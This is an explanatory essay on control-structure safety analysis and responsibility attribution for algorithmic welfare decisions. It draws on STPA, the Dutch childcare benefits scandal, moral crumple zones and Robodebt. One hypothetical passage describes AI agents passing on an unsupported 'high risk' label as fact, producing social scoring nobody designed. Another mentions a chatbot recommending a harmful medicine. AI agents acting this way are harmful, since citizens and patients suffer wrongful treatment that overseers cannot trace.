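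#### Appeal results that never reach the designer

When the appeal officer reverses a refusal, Marta and the caseworker hear about it. The diagram has no arrow from the appeal to the designer, whose only feedback is test data.

Suppose the software counts the same wages twice in 1,200 claims a year, leading to 400 wrongful refusals, and 40 of those claimants appeal and win. The appeal officer sees less than one such case a week and corrects each one. Although everyone involved in the appeals has done their job, the other 360 people remain without support, and the software causes about 400 more wrongful refusals the following year.

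If the city sent the designer the 40 results with the reason for each, the designer could lower the cutoff from 95 to 85, which would cut affected claims to 100 and wrongful refusals from this cause to about 33. But the lower cutoff would also understate some people's incomes, and people who receive too much money rarely appeal. A designer who heard only about appeals would have reason to keep lowering the cutoff without ever learning of the overpayments. The diagram therefore needs another arrow, from a random sample of granted claims to the designer.

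#### A speed target that acts on the caseworker

The map includes targets only in the row about which flagged cases get a full review. In the diagram, the manager's target is a control action. Leveson and Thomas count assigning priorities as a form of control, though it is less direct than giving an order.

To clear 3,000 flagged cases a month, each of the three caseworkers has to close 50 a day, which leaves time for about six full reviews. If a backlog builds up and the manager raises the target to 60, each caseworker has time for only four or five. Raising the target by a fifth therefore removes about a quarter of the full reviews. At 90 cases a day, there would be no time for any.

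The feedback the manager receives makes this look like a success. The number of closed cases rises from 50 to 60, and a wrongful refusal counts the same as a correct one. Appeals would reveal some of the harm, but their results don't reach the manager either. Gaube and colleagues also say that productivity targets undermine oversight when they reward quick acceptance of a system's output.

### Unsafe control actions

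An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and each can apply to people as well as software.

| How it is unsafe | Example in Marta's city | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The caseworker does not correct the total when it includes the same wages twice | H1 |
| The controller acts | The caseworker refuses a claim when the claimant's true income is below the limit | H1 |
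| The timing or order is wrong | The caseworker grants a claim after the rent is due | H2 |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The city keeps a payment suspended after the caseworker has confirmed the income | H2 |

A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and a link to the hazard. The context matters most, because refusing a claim is often correct. It has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's belief about it. "The caseworker refuses because they wrongly believe that the income is 2,400" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and could lead an analyst to miss unsafe refusals that happen for other reasons.

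The same procedure applies to people who never handle a claim. The designer leaves the cutoff at 95 when the software is missing 1,200 duplicates a year. The manager raises the target when caseworkers are already skipping payslips. A legal test that focuses on the person who approves the refusal would not cover either action.

STPA is a worst-case method, so a wrongful refusal stays on the list even if safeguards such as a right to appeal exist. The list also doesn't show how often each action occurs. Analysts can rank the actions by the losses they lead to, but they need data to know whether double-counted wages or misread payslips cause more refusals.

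### Loss scenarios

For each unsafe action, the analyst works backwards to ask why a controller might take it. Besides physical breakdowns, Leveson and Thomas give three kinds of reason, all of which could apply to Marta's refusal:

- The controller follows a flawed procedure. The office manual may instruct caseworkers to open the file only when the score is very high.
- Another controller gives an unsafe instruction, such as the target of 60 cases a day.
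- The process model is wrong. The feedback may be false or late, the caseworker may misread it, or it may not exist.

A full scenario combines these reasons into one explanation. The software treats two spellings of a name as two employers, so the screen shows a total of 2,400. The caseworker has 60 cases to close that day and accepts the total without opening the payslips. The caseworker refuses Marta's claim, which should succeed, and she gets no support. The city could prevent this without a better scoring model by showing the payslips beside the total, lowering the target or asking Marta about the employers.

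In some scenarios, the decision is correct but the system fails to carry it out. For example, a caseworker may grant Marta's claim while the payment software still holds the old refusal. The Dutch agencies whose staff could not delete a withdrawn decision had this kind of problem.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits, which left many of them in serious debt. The government resigned over this in January 2021. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applied STPA to the tax administration's processes at the time and found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

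One problem was a lack of coordination between controllers. Several divisions could enter and update risk signals in one central database, but each followed its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. The data got worse, and so did the decisions that relied on it.

Another was a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. The administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal about a person on the list and sent it to a caseworker to check. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test these models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

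Such a loop is dangerous because it can make a model rate one group as riskier than another when their error rates are the same. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in each of two groups have made a mistake in their applications. Officials check 1,000 people in the first group and 100 in the second, and find 20 mistakes in the first and two in the second. A model that learns from these totals will rate the first group as ten times riskier and send still more of its members for checks.

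The last mechanism was a misunderstood signal. Officials marked some cases with a "1x1" box, which meant that a person needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, so they denied people a personal payment plan. These caseworkers had a false process model, as did the spacecraft's computer. An actor-task map that listed "reads the 1x1 box" would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

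Such mechanisms are easier to find after a scandal than before one, so this analysis does not prove that STPA would have prevented the harm. In an earlier thesis, *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (2024), Enbergs found that the benefits office was broadly unable to identify, control and recover from problematic states. Enbergs proposed that agencies write down the assumptions a system's safety depends on and monitor whether they still hold. Marta's city could track how many claims contain two similar employer names with identical wages, since its software assumes that different names mean different employers. Enbergs tested the proposal only in a workshop and called for empirical studies of its usefulness.

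### Mapping Dutch social security

The scandal led the Dutch government to create an algorithm watchdog within Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, where Wybe Segeren studied the use of algorithms in social security as a research intern. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) looks beyond the single organisations that STPA usually covers. It examines two agencies that pay benefits, the Unemployment Insurance Agency (UWV) and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), and the bodies around them. Neither agency is the tax administration that caused the scandal.

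The analysis began with a formal chart of the actors and their official relations, based on documents and expert interviews. The chart includes ministries, supervisors, benefit agencies and groups that represent citizens. It showed that the new watchdog had no formal powers over algorithms in social security at the time and had to rely on persuasion and on other supervisors. The groups representing citizens also had little formal power.

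The accompanying analysis of the actors' aims found that the agencies face conflicting demands. They must serve citizens but also act against fraud, and fit decisions to individuals but also treat everyone equally. Segeren and colleagues argue that political pressure shifts the balance. In the early 2010s the emphasis was on efficiency and fighting fraud, which helped bring about the scandal. It then moved towards care, and has recently begun to move back towards efficiency.

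#### From the chart to the diagrams

Segeren (2024), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, turned the chart into a control diagram by replacing each formal relation with the control actions and feedback that pass between the two actors. In the resulting diagram, a citizen's complaint to the ombudsman may influence a report, which may reach politicians, who may change a law, which changes what the agency does to citizens. This feedback loop is far too long to correct one person's benefit or a faulty cutoff quickly.

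UWV's diagram also includes a useful short loop. An algorithm selects 70 per cent of the cases that employees investigate, and the other 30 per cent are chosen at random. Employees do not know which cases are which, as in the mixed lists that the Dutch data protection authority suggests. The random cases could also protect against a runaway loop, because they show how often problems occur among people the algorithm did not select.

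#### What the analysis found

Segeren and colleagues defined six losses:

1. A citizen uses benefits without being entitled to them, deliberately or by accident.
2. A citizen does not use benefits to which they are entitled.
3. An agency assesses a benefit incorrectly.
4. A citizen faces unjust or disproportionate investigations or measures.
5. A citizen does not get help efficiently.
6. A citizen cannot exercise their rights.

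They linked these losses to three hazards and developed a loss scenario for each.

| Hazard | Losses | Main factors in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms use flawed logic | 3, 4, 5 | Developers do not involve citizens enough, and narrow performance measures hide warning signs |
| Algorithms use flawed information | 1, 3, 4 | Agencies share late or incorrect data, or define the same term differently |
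| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms | 1, 2, 6 | Complex rules and poor explanations make it hard to contest a decision or find the source of a mistake |

The unsafe control actions fall into three classes. Some occur in the process that uses the algorithm, such as calculating a benefit or opening an investigation. Others occur elsewhere in the agency, when it develops, maintains or monitors algorithms or when managers instruct staff. The rest occur outside the agency, for example when lawmakers write policy or other agencies transfer data automatically.

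The scenario about flawed logic is the most relevant to discretion. Segeren and colleagues think that giving employees more latitude might prevent some harm, but only if they have the knowledge, ability and freedom to intervene. Training, management instructions, ministries and laws all affect whether they have these. On this account, a city would achieve very little by only telling Marta's caseworker to "use your judgement".

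The scenario about information involves SUWInet, a network through which Dutch agencies exchange data. A change in one agency's records can affect people's benefits elsewhere, sometimes automatically. *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* attributes such effects mainly to the lack of a controller above the agencies. Each organisation arranges its own laws, and nobody is responsible for preventing overlap.

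#### The limits of the study

Segeren and colleagues report that their control diagrams were too complex to print in the article, so they described six general features instead. Segeren's thesis prints the diagrams, but the one for UWV takes up two pages, and Segeren cut some of the lines to keep it legible. A diagram loses much of its value if managers can't read it in a meeting, even if it is accurate. Several connections are also based on assumptions, especially at SVB, where fewer internal documents were available.

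The wider scope also required choices about what to include, which makes the result more subjective. The interviews and the actors' own views guided these choices. The thesis covers only losses to citizens, not financial or reputational damage to the agencies.

General constraints proved hardest to set, and the article omits them. The thesis offers some, such as "data quality must be upheld", but a designer cannot tell from this when a system has broken the rule. In the handbook's aircraft example, a constraint requires braking to begin within a set number of seconds after landing. People in aviation also broadly agree on what counts as unsafe. In welfare, people disagree about how many wrongful investigations are acceptable to catch one fraud, and a diagram cannot resolve that disagreement.

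The hazards also cover more than the handbook recommends. Flawed logic in an algorithm, for example, is a cause inside one component, as double-counted wages are. As a result, the scenarios largely restate the hazards in more detail. The study is better at showing how many organisations can contribute to a harm than at identifying which control action an agency should change first.

### Layers of oversight

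STPA starts from losses and identifies gaps in control. The architecture that Gaube and colleagues proposed in March 2026 starts from the oversight an organisation needs and arranges it in layers. The task layer sits inside the oversight layer, which can be divided into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

Overseers in each oversight layer follow the same loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects. They can pass a problem they can't solve to another layer.

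The main example is a hospital that uses AI to detect acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and decides on treatment. The risks include missed bleeding, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

| Layer | Who acts | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
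| Task | Radiologist or emergency doctor | The scan and the tool's output | Make the diagnosis |
| Real-time oversight | Radiologist | Errors in the output for one patient | Override the tool and correct the report |
| Systemic oversight | Clinical safety officer, clinical lead and a governance committee | Trends in false alarms and missed findings | Restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it or report to the vendor |
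| Compliance oversight | Compliance officer | Patient reports | Require the hospital to have the model retrained |

The radiologist appears in two layers, and the connection between the layers matters as much as the work in each. Suppose eight radiologists each correct one missed bleed in a month, all on images from the same new scanner. None of them has reason to suspect anything unusual. The clinical safety officer could see the pattern, but only if the hospital records each correction and the scanner used.

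Marta's city has no systemic layer, so nobody acts on the results of appeals. If the city created one, the appeal officer could pass each reversal to an analyst, who would look for patterns and ask the designer to change the cutoff. The city would also have to give the analyst authority to insist on the change, because otherwise the new arrow in the diagram would lead to someone who could not act on the information.

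The layers are easier to draw than a full control structure and give an organisation a list of roles to fill, but they are less likely to expose the manager's speed target. An analyst could record the target as a background fact in the template's space for each layer's rules and working conditions, whereas in STPA it is an action that someone took and could reverse.

### Diagrams for several AI agents

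Control diagrams work best when it is clear who has authority over whom, which is harder to establish when several AI systems exchange information and act on one another's outputs. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a notation for this situation called Agentology.

Its structure diagrams use different symbols for humans, deterministic software (which always gives the same output for the same input) and probabilistic software (whose output nobody can fully predict). Different lines distinguish agents that inform each other, agents that communicate in both directions, and agents that coordinate through a change in their shared surroundings. Other symbols mark a process's triggers and effects. Separate process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback and higher levels for patterns that emerge from many small interactions.

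Darius and colleagues apply the notation to an imagined welfare system in which citizens' agents submit claims and public agencies' agents assess them. One agency's agent labels a person "high risk". Other agencies' agents receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact. Many of them use similar data and methods, so they reach similar conclusions, which seems to confirm the label. The result is a system of social scoring that nobody designed. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare system that used such interacting agents. They present the scenario as a warning, but the label works much like the real Dutch "1x1" box.

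The notation adds little in Marta's city, where one scoring model sends its output to one caseworker. It would become useful if Marta's own agent filed her claim, the city's agent scored it, and agents at the housing office and the job centre reused the score. Four agents have six possible pairwise connections, and ten have 45. Three matching "high risk" labels might come from a single mistake about her employers. A structure diagram would show that all three labels trace back to the same source.

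An Agentology diagram would not show who could correct a mistake, because the same kind of line can mean that one agent informs another or delegates a task to it. An analyst who wants to know whether a housing office may reject a city's score would still have to draw a control diagram.

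## Diagrams of responsibility

A control diagram of Marta's city shows who could have acted differently, but not who should answer for the refusal. Calling the designer, the manager or the caseworker "responsible" might mean that this person caused the refusal, had the job of preventing it, could face a penalty in court, or deserves blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings and draws each as its own line in a diagram. It starts from the sentence "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and lists the options for each of the sentence's three parts.

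### Actors, occurrences and four senses of "responsible"

An actor can be an AI-based system, an individual or an institution. In this framework, software can cause things and have tasks, but it can't have legal or moral duties, face liability or deserve blame. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and Porter and colleagues regard them as lacking moral agency because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Institutions can be responsible in every sense. Naming an institution is also useful when nobody can tell which individual inside it made a decision.

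There are seven kinds of occurrence. People and institutions have decisions, actions and omissions. Software has its own versions of these three, marked with an asterisk. The seventh kind is a consequence, such as an injury. In Marta's case, the software's recommendation to refuse is a decision\*, the caseworker's refusal is a decision, and the loss of her rent support is a consequence.

The four senses of responsibility come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

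| Sense | Meaning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | A was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for O |
| Role | A had a task, a legal duty or a moral duty concerning O | None, but the role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with A's other duties |
| Legal liability | A is liable to punishment or must pay compensation for O | For most crimes, the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach, harm caused by the breach, and harm of the kind the duty covers |
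| Moral | O was A's doing (attributability), or A also deserves blame for it (accountability) | For attributability, A was a cause, could practically have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; for accountability, A also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care |

Under the causal condition, known as the NESS test, two mistakes are both causes of a refusal if each would have been enough without the other. For example, counting Marta's cleaning wages twice puts her over the income limit, and counting her café wages twice would do the same. If the software made both mistakes, correcting only one would still leave her over the limit. Both are causes under the NESS test, but neither would be under a test that excluded any mistake without which she would still have been refused.

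This threshold is so low that even the council's income limit counts as a cause of the refusal. Porter and colleagues therefore stress that causing something is necessary but never sufficient for legal liability and moral responsibility. People often forget this, and NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame.

In the diagram, a labelled line runs from an actor to an occurrence, and causal lines can connect one occurrence to another. Porter and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed vessel. In the scenario, a remote operator sees the collision coming but loses the connection before they can change course. The ship's software takes over and fails to identify the other vessel in time, partly because salt covers the cameras. Porter and colleagues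 draw this chain of events first, then add lines for causal, role, liability and moral responsibility in turn.

The failure to steer is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no control at that moment. But the operator might have warned the other crew, so the analyst adds this to the diagram as a new occurrence, with a dashed line for possible responsibility. The ship's owner could have kept the cameras clean and could probably have foreseen the danger. Working through the layers in this order keeps an analyst from immediately blaming the nearest person.

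### Adding tasks and resources

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns the framework into a notation for safety engineers. It adds resources, which are things one actor produces and another may use, such as a warning, a patient database or a software library. It also adds lines to show that one element uses another, is subordinate to it, acts in its place, or has some looser association with it.

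The introductory example is a self-driving car with a safety driver. The AI system has the task of monitoring for pedestrians in the car's path. If it detects one, it produces a collision warning, which is a resource. The safety driver uses the warning and has the task of intervening.

Suppose the system monitors poorly and warns the driver late, so the driver intervenes late and the car hits someone. In the diagram drawn after the crash, the software's task line becomes a causal line, while the driver's may become a line of moral accountability or even legal liability. The software contributed to the driver's lateness, but software can't be blamed, so the driver is the only one in the diagram who can be. To trace responsibility further, the analyst has to extend the diagram to the people who designed the system or supplied its training data.

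Ryan and colleagues use guidewords to find such problems in advance. For each task, the analyst asks whether it could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late or incorrect, and how that would affect everyone who depends on it.

They tried the method on two real systems. One was the Uber car in the fatal 2018 crash. That car also gave its warning too late. Their diagram traces the crash past the distracted driver to Uber's poor risk analysis, its limited monitoring of the driver's attention, and the weak safety culture that contributed to both. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with the victim's family out of court, so no court ruled on its civil liability.

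The other was a tool that Ryan and colleagues are developing to predict complications in patients with type 2 diabetes. Applying the guidewords revealed flaws in the patient data and software libraries behind it. The developers were responsible for some remedies, such as checking data quality. But most remedies for wrong or conflicting predictions required the clinician to consult the tool's explanation, talk to the patient or rely on clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the tool might increase the risk that clinicians carry instead of reducing it.

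### One refusal as a responsibility diagram

Suppose the manager has raised the target to 60 cases a day. The table lists the main lines in a responsibility diagram of the refusal.

| Occurrence | Actor | Senses of responsibility | Could the actor have prevented the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission\*: does not match the two spellings | Matching software | Causal, task | It could not choose |
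| Decision: sets the cutoff at 95 | Designer | Causal, task; moral if tests showed missed duplicates | Yes, but the designer saw only test data |
| Decision: sets a target of 60 cases a day | Manager | Causal, task, probably moral | Yes, and the manager could work out how few files anyone would open |
| Omission: assigns nobody to study patterns in refusals | City | Causal, role, probably moral | Yes, by finding the error before Marta applied |
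| Omission: does not open the payslips | Caseworker | Causal, task, moral in part | Yes in this file, but not in most files |
| Decision: refuses the claim | Caseworker | Causal, task, legal duty to decide correctly | Only with a reason to doubt the total |

The total of 2,400 is a resource that the software produces and the caseworker uses. The caseworker is also subordinate to the manager. These two lines in the diagram show why the final decision is a poor place to stop tracing responsibility, since the software supplies the wrong total and the manager limits the time for checking it.

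The hardest judgement is whether the caseworker could practically have chosen otherwise. Considering Marta's file alone, they could have, because opening it would have taken a few minutes. But they had time to fully review only five of the 60 files, and nothing on the screen showed that Marta's should be one of them. The caseworker's role also fails two of Porter and colleagues' criteria, because checking every income isn't achievable and the duty to decide correctly conflicts with the target. An analyst should therefore mark the caseworker's task as overloaded and assign more of the moral responsibility to the manager who overloaded it.

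The legal lines need care because Porter and colleagues cover criminal and civil liability but not public law, which governs public bodies. Marta's main remedy is an appeal, which can reverse the refusal without finding anyone at fault. An analyst can add a line for the city's legal duty to decide claims correctly. A rule like Italy's, which keeps a person solely responsible for the outcome, would also add a legal line to the caseworker, who would answer for a total they did not produce or have time to check.

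### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this mismatch. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had put off repairs.

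In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, which works correctly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. By that standard the Flight 447 autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. The same reasoning could apply in Marta's city, where the matching software followed its cutoff exactly. An inspector who tested the software against its specification would find no fault and might blame the caseworker.

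Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating, in which people pick someone to blame. Here, the technology appears faultless because of how organisations design, certify and describe it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in healthcare, where a chatbot recommends a medicine the patient shouldn't take and the nurse assigned to check the recommendation gets the blame.

Porter and colleagues call the legal counterpart a "liability sink", which arises partly because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. They do not excuse operators altogether. The Uber driver was negligent, for example, and an operator may deserve some but not all of the blame.

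Operators do not always end up in this position. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Marta's refusal would never make the news, but her appeal file could have a similar effect because it records who refused the claim and not who set the cutoff.

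Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents and mostly American press coverage, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Some experimental evidence supports it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments in which about 1,800 participants considered a harmful mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans, with no indication of which member was at fault. Participants gave a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that person. The results suggest that people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous. These were imagined cases, and a manager or judge might reason differently about a real one.

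How responsible people feel is also a poor guide to what they could have done. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on the group, the software offered six, four, two or only one action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Having a choice was apparently enough to make people feel more responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, such as a "disagree" button that changes nothing.

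### Responsibility gaps

A moral crumple zone puts responsibility on the wrong person, while a responsibility gap leaves nobody who can rightly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and people can't fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning after they release it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do.

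Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of four gaps:

- In a **culpability gap**, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when Marta's caseworker can't tell her where the 2,400 came from.
- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens can't get an explanation from an agency, because the relevant choices have moved to technical specialists or private companies.
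- In an **active responsibility gap**, the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it from doing harm.

None of these requires software that learns. Large bureaucracies have long produced culpability gaps through what theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

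Philosophers disagree about how serious the gaps are. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "fatalists" for those who think the problem has no solution and "deflationists" for those who think it is not a real problem. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), deflationists believe that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues, against Matthias, that there is an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm that AI causes.

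Marta's refusal fits the last view better than it fits Matthias's view. The manager and the city had control and could have foreseen the harm, and the same may be true of the designer. A culpability gap would be more plausible if a scoring model had changed its own behaviour in a way no test could have revealed. The city still has a public accountability gap, because Marta cannot find out that a cutoff exists or who chose it.

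Some philosophers see an advantage in responsibility gaps, since they spare people unfair blame and the burden of deciding. Ryan and colleagues reject this as a reason to leave responsibility unclear. They want to clarify it to prevent unfair blame and learn from mistakes, within what safety engineers call a just culture, where staff can report incidents without fear.

### Disputed lines and self-serving diagrams

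A finished diagram can look more objective than it is. Ryan and colleagues concede that deciding who is morally accountable "may be highly subjective" and leave stricter criteria to future research. In their Uber diagram, they made the company morally responsible for its weak safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, since it had acted under commercial pressure and staff felt unable to raise concerns. That seems too generous to the company. Pressure may excuse an engineer, but a company that discourages its staff from speaking up has created part of the pressure. Porter and colleagues respond to the general worry about subjectivity by arguing that the conditions at least help people state exactly what is unclear, such as whether a harm fell within the scope of a legal duty.

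The lines also have no weights, so in the ship example the software's final failure counts no more than a decision taken long before the voyage. Porter and colleagues left them out to avoid disputes about which cause matters most, and note that philosophers have proposed several measures that users could add. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) develops a numerical degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how an action affects the probability of an unwanted outcome and on what each party knew.

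Even a numerical measure of influence depends on which event the analyst chooses to explain. If the designer lowered the cutoff from 95 to 85, the risk of wrongful refusal for a claimant with a duplicated employer would fall from 20 per cent (400 of 2,000 claims) to under 2 per cent. But once Marta's total was 2,400, the caseworker could have cut her risk from near certainty to almost nothing by opening her file. The caseworker therefore had more influence than the designer on Marta's refusal, but less on the year's refusals as a whole.

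Whoever draws the diagram decides where it ends and whose tasks it includes. Ryan and colleagues suggest that developers can use their diagrams as evidence of due diligence and potentially as a defence after an accident. This is fair, because careful engineers should not take the blame for everything that goes wrong. But a vendor could use the same notation to give the caseworker the task "checks every recommendation" and leave out the target of 60 cases a day. The vendor's tasks would then look complete, and the city would bear every remaining risk.

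This is a realistic concern. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) modelled a recruitment system and compared its model with the provider's own risk assessment. The provider had concentrated on properties of the AI model, such as accuracy, and had not fully dealt with automation bias. Some responsibilities had no clear owner, and the remaining risks could shift to the organisation using the system. The researchers considered their analysis incomplete until they had also modelled that organisation's recruitment process. In Marta's city, that would mean having caseworkers draw their own version of the vendor's diagram and comparing the two.

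## The methods applied to three real systems

An analyst can fill in every cell of a map of Marta's city because the city is invented. For a real system, the analyst has only what inquiries, regulators and reporters have revealed, and the amount varies greatly. Australia's public inquiry into the welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt had the power to demand documents and question witnesses. A regulator investigated how the ride-hailing company Uber deactivated drivers, but Uber disputes part of the regulator's account and has appealed. The United States has not published its findings on a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

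### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long compared the income that people declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. According to the overview of the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department used to pick out about 20,000 files a year where the two differed and an overpayment was most likely. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give more detail.

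Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The plan was to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. People received a letter asking them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. If the average for any fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software counted the person as overpaid for that fortnight and raised a debt.

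Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming a benefit, then lost her job and claimed one for the next 13. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she owes nothing. But the software would average her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each. It would calculate that she was overpaid A$100 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and claim back A$1,300, or A$1,430 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty.

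The government stopped using the method in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for the inquiry, estimated that about 433,000 people had invalid debts. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

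A class action had produced about A$112 million in compensation by 2022, but the claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administration costs. TRT World puts the full cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

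#### The label and the map

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the online scheme comes closest to level 6, at which the computer acts unless a person objects in time. On the scale, that person works with the computer, but under Robodebt it was the person who would owe the money. "Human out of the loop" describes the officials' position well enough, but it suggests that putting them back in the loop would have solved the problem.

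The 2015 trials cast doubt on that. Besides a pilot, the department ran a manual version of the scheme. Staff did the work, but if the person did not respond, they still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt. An analyst would have rated this version as much less automated, yet its debts had the same flaw.

An actor-task map locates the flaw in the tasks before the decision.

| Task | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
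|---|---|---|
| Find out what the person earned each fortnight | Compliance officer, from the file, the person and the employer | The person, for periods up to five years earlier |
| Work out fortnightly income | Officer, who used averages only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement | Software, by averaging, unless the person gave evidence that the department accepted |
| Decide whether there is a debt | Officer | Software, in most cases |
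| Act if the person supplies nothing | Officer could ask the employer | Software raised a debt |

The last row matters most. When a recipient did not reply, an officer still had to find evidence of a debt, whereas the software treated the lack of a reply as sufficient grounds for one. The department moved both the burden of proof and the officer's work to the recipient.

Recipients could change the result, so they had causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense, but they often lacked the knowledge to use it. When the scheme started, the department told people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. People who logged on and confirmed a correct annual total had no warning that the software would average it and raise a debt. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to make people respond online. In the pilots, only about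 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so the department could expect the default to decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

Some debts also contained Marta's error. The software failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice.

#### Where the warnings stopped

In a control diagram, a legal warning is feedback, and it can correct a system only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. Two departments could have changed the scheme. Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. Readers can trace each warning in the Royal Commission's overview.

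| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change, but the proposal to Cabinet said that it would not and left out averaging |
| During the scheme | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed agencies' decisions, cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them | Human Services corrected those debts and kept averaging |
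| 2017 and 2018 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, questioned whether averaging was legal | Officials offered reassurance, and neither the 2017 nor the 2019 report raised the question |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that the law did not permit averaging | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt in a Federal Court case, Masterton | Human Services recalculated the debt to nil, but also sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
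| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government settled another court case and stopped relying on averages alone |

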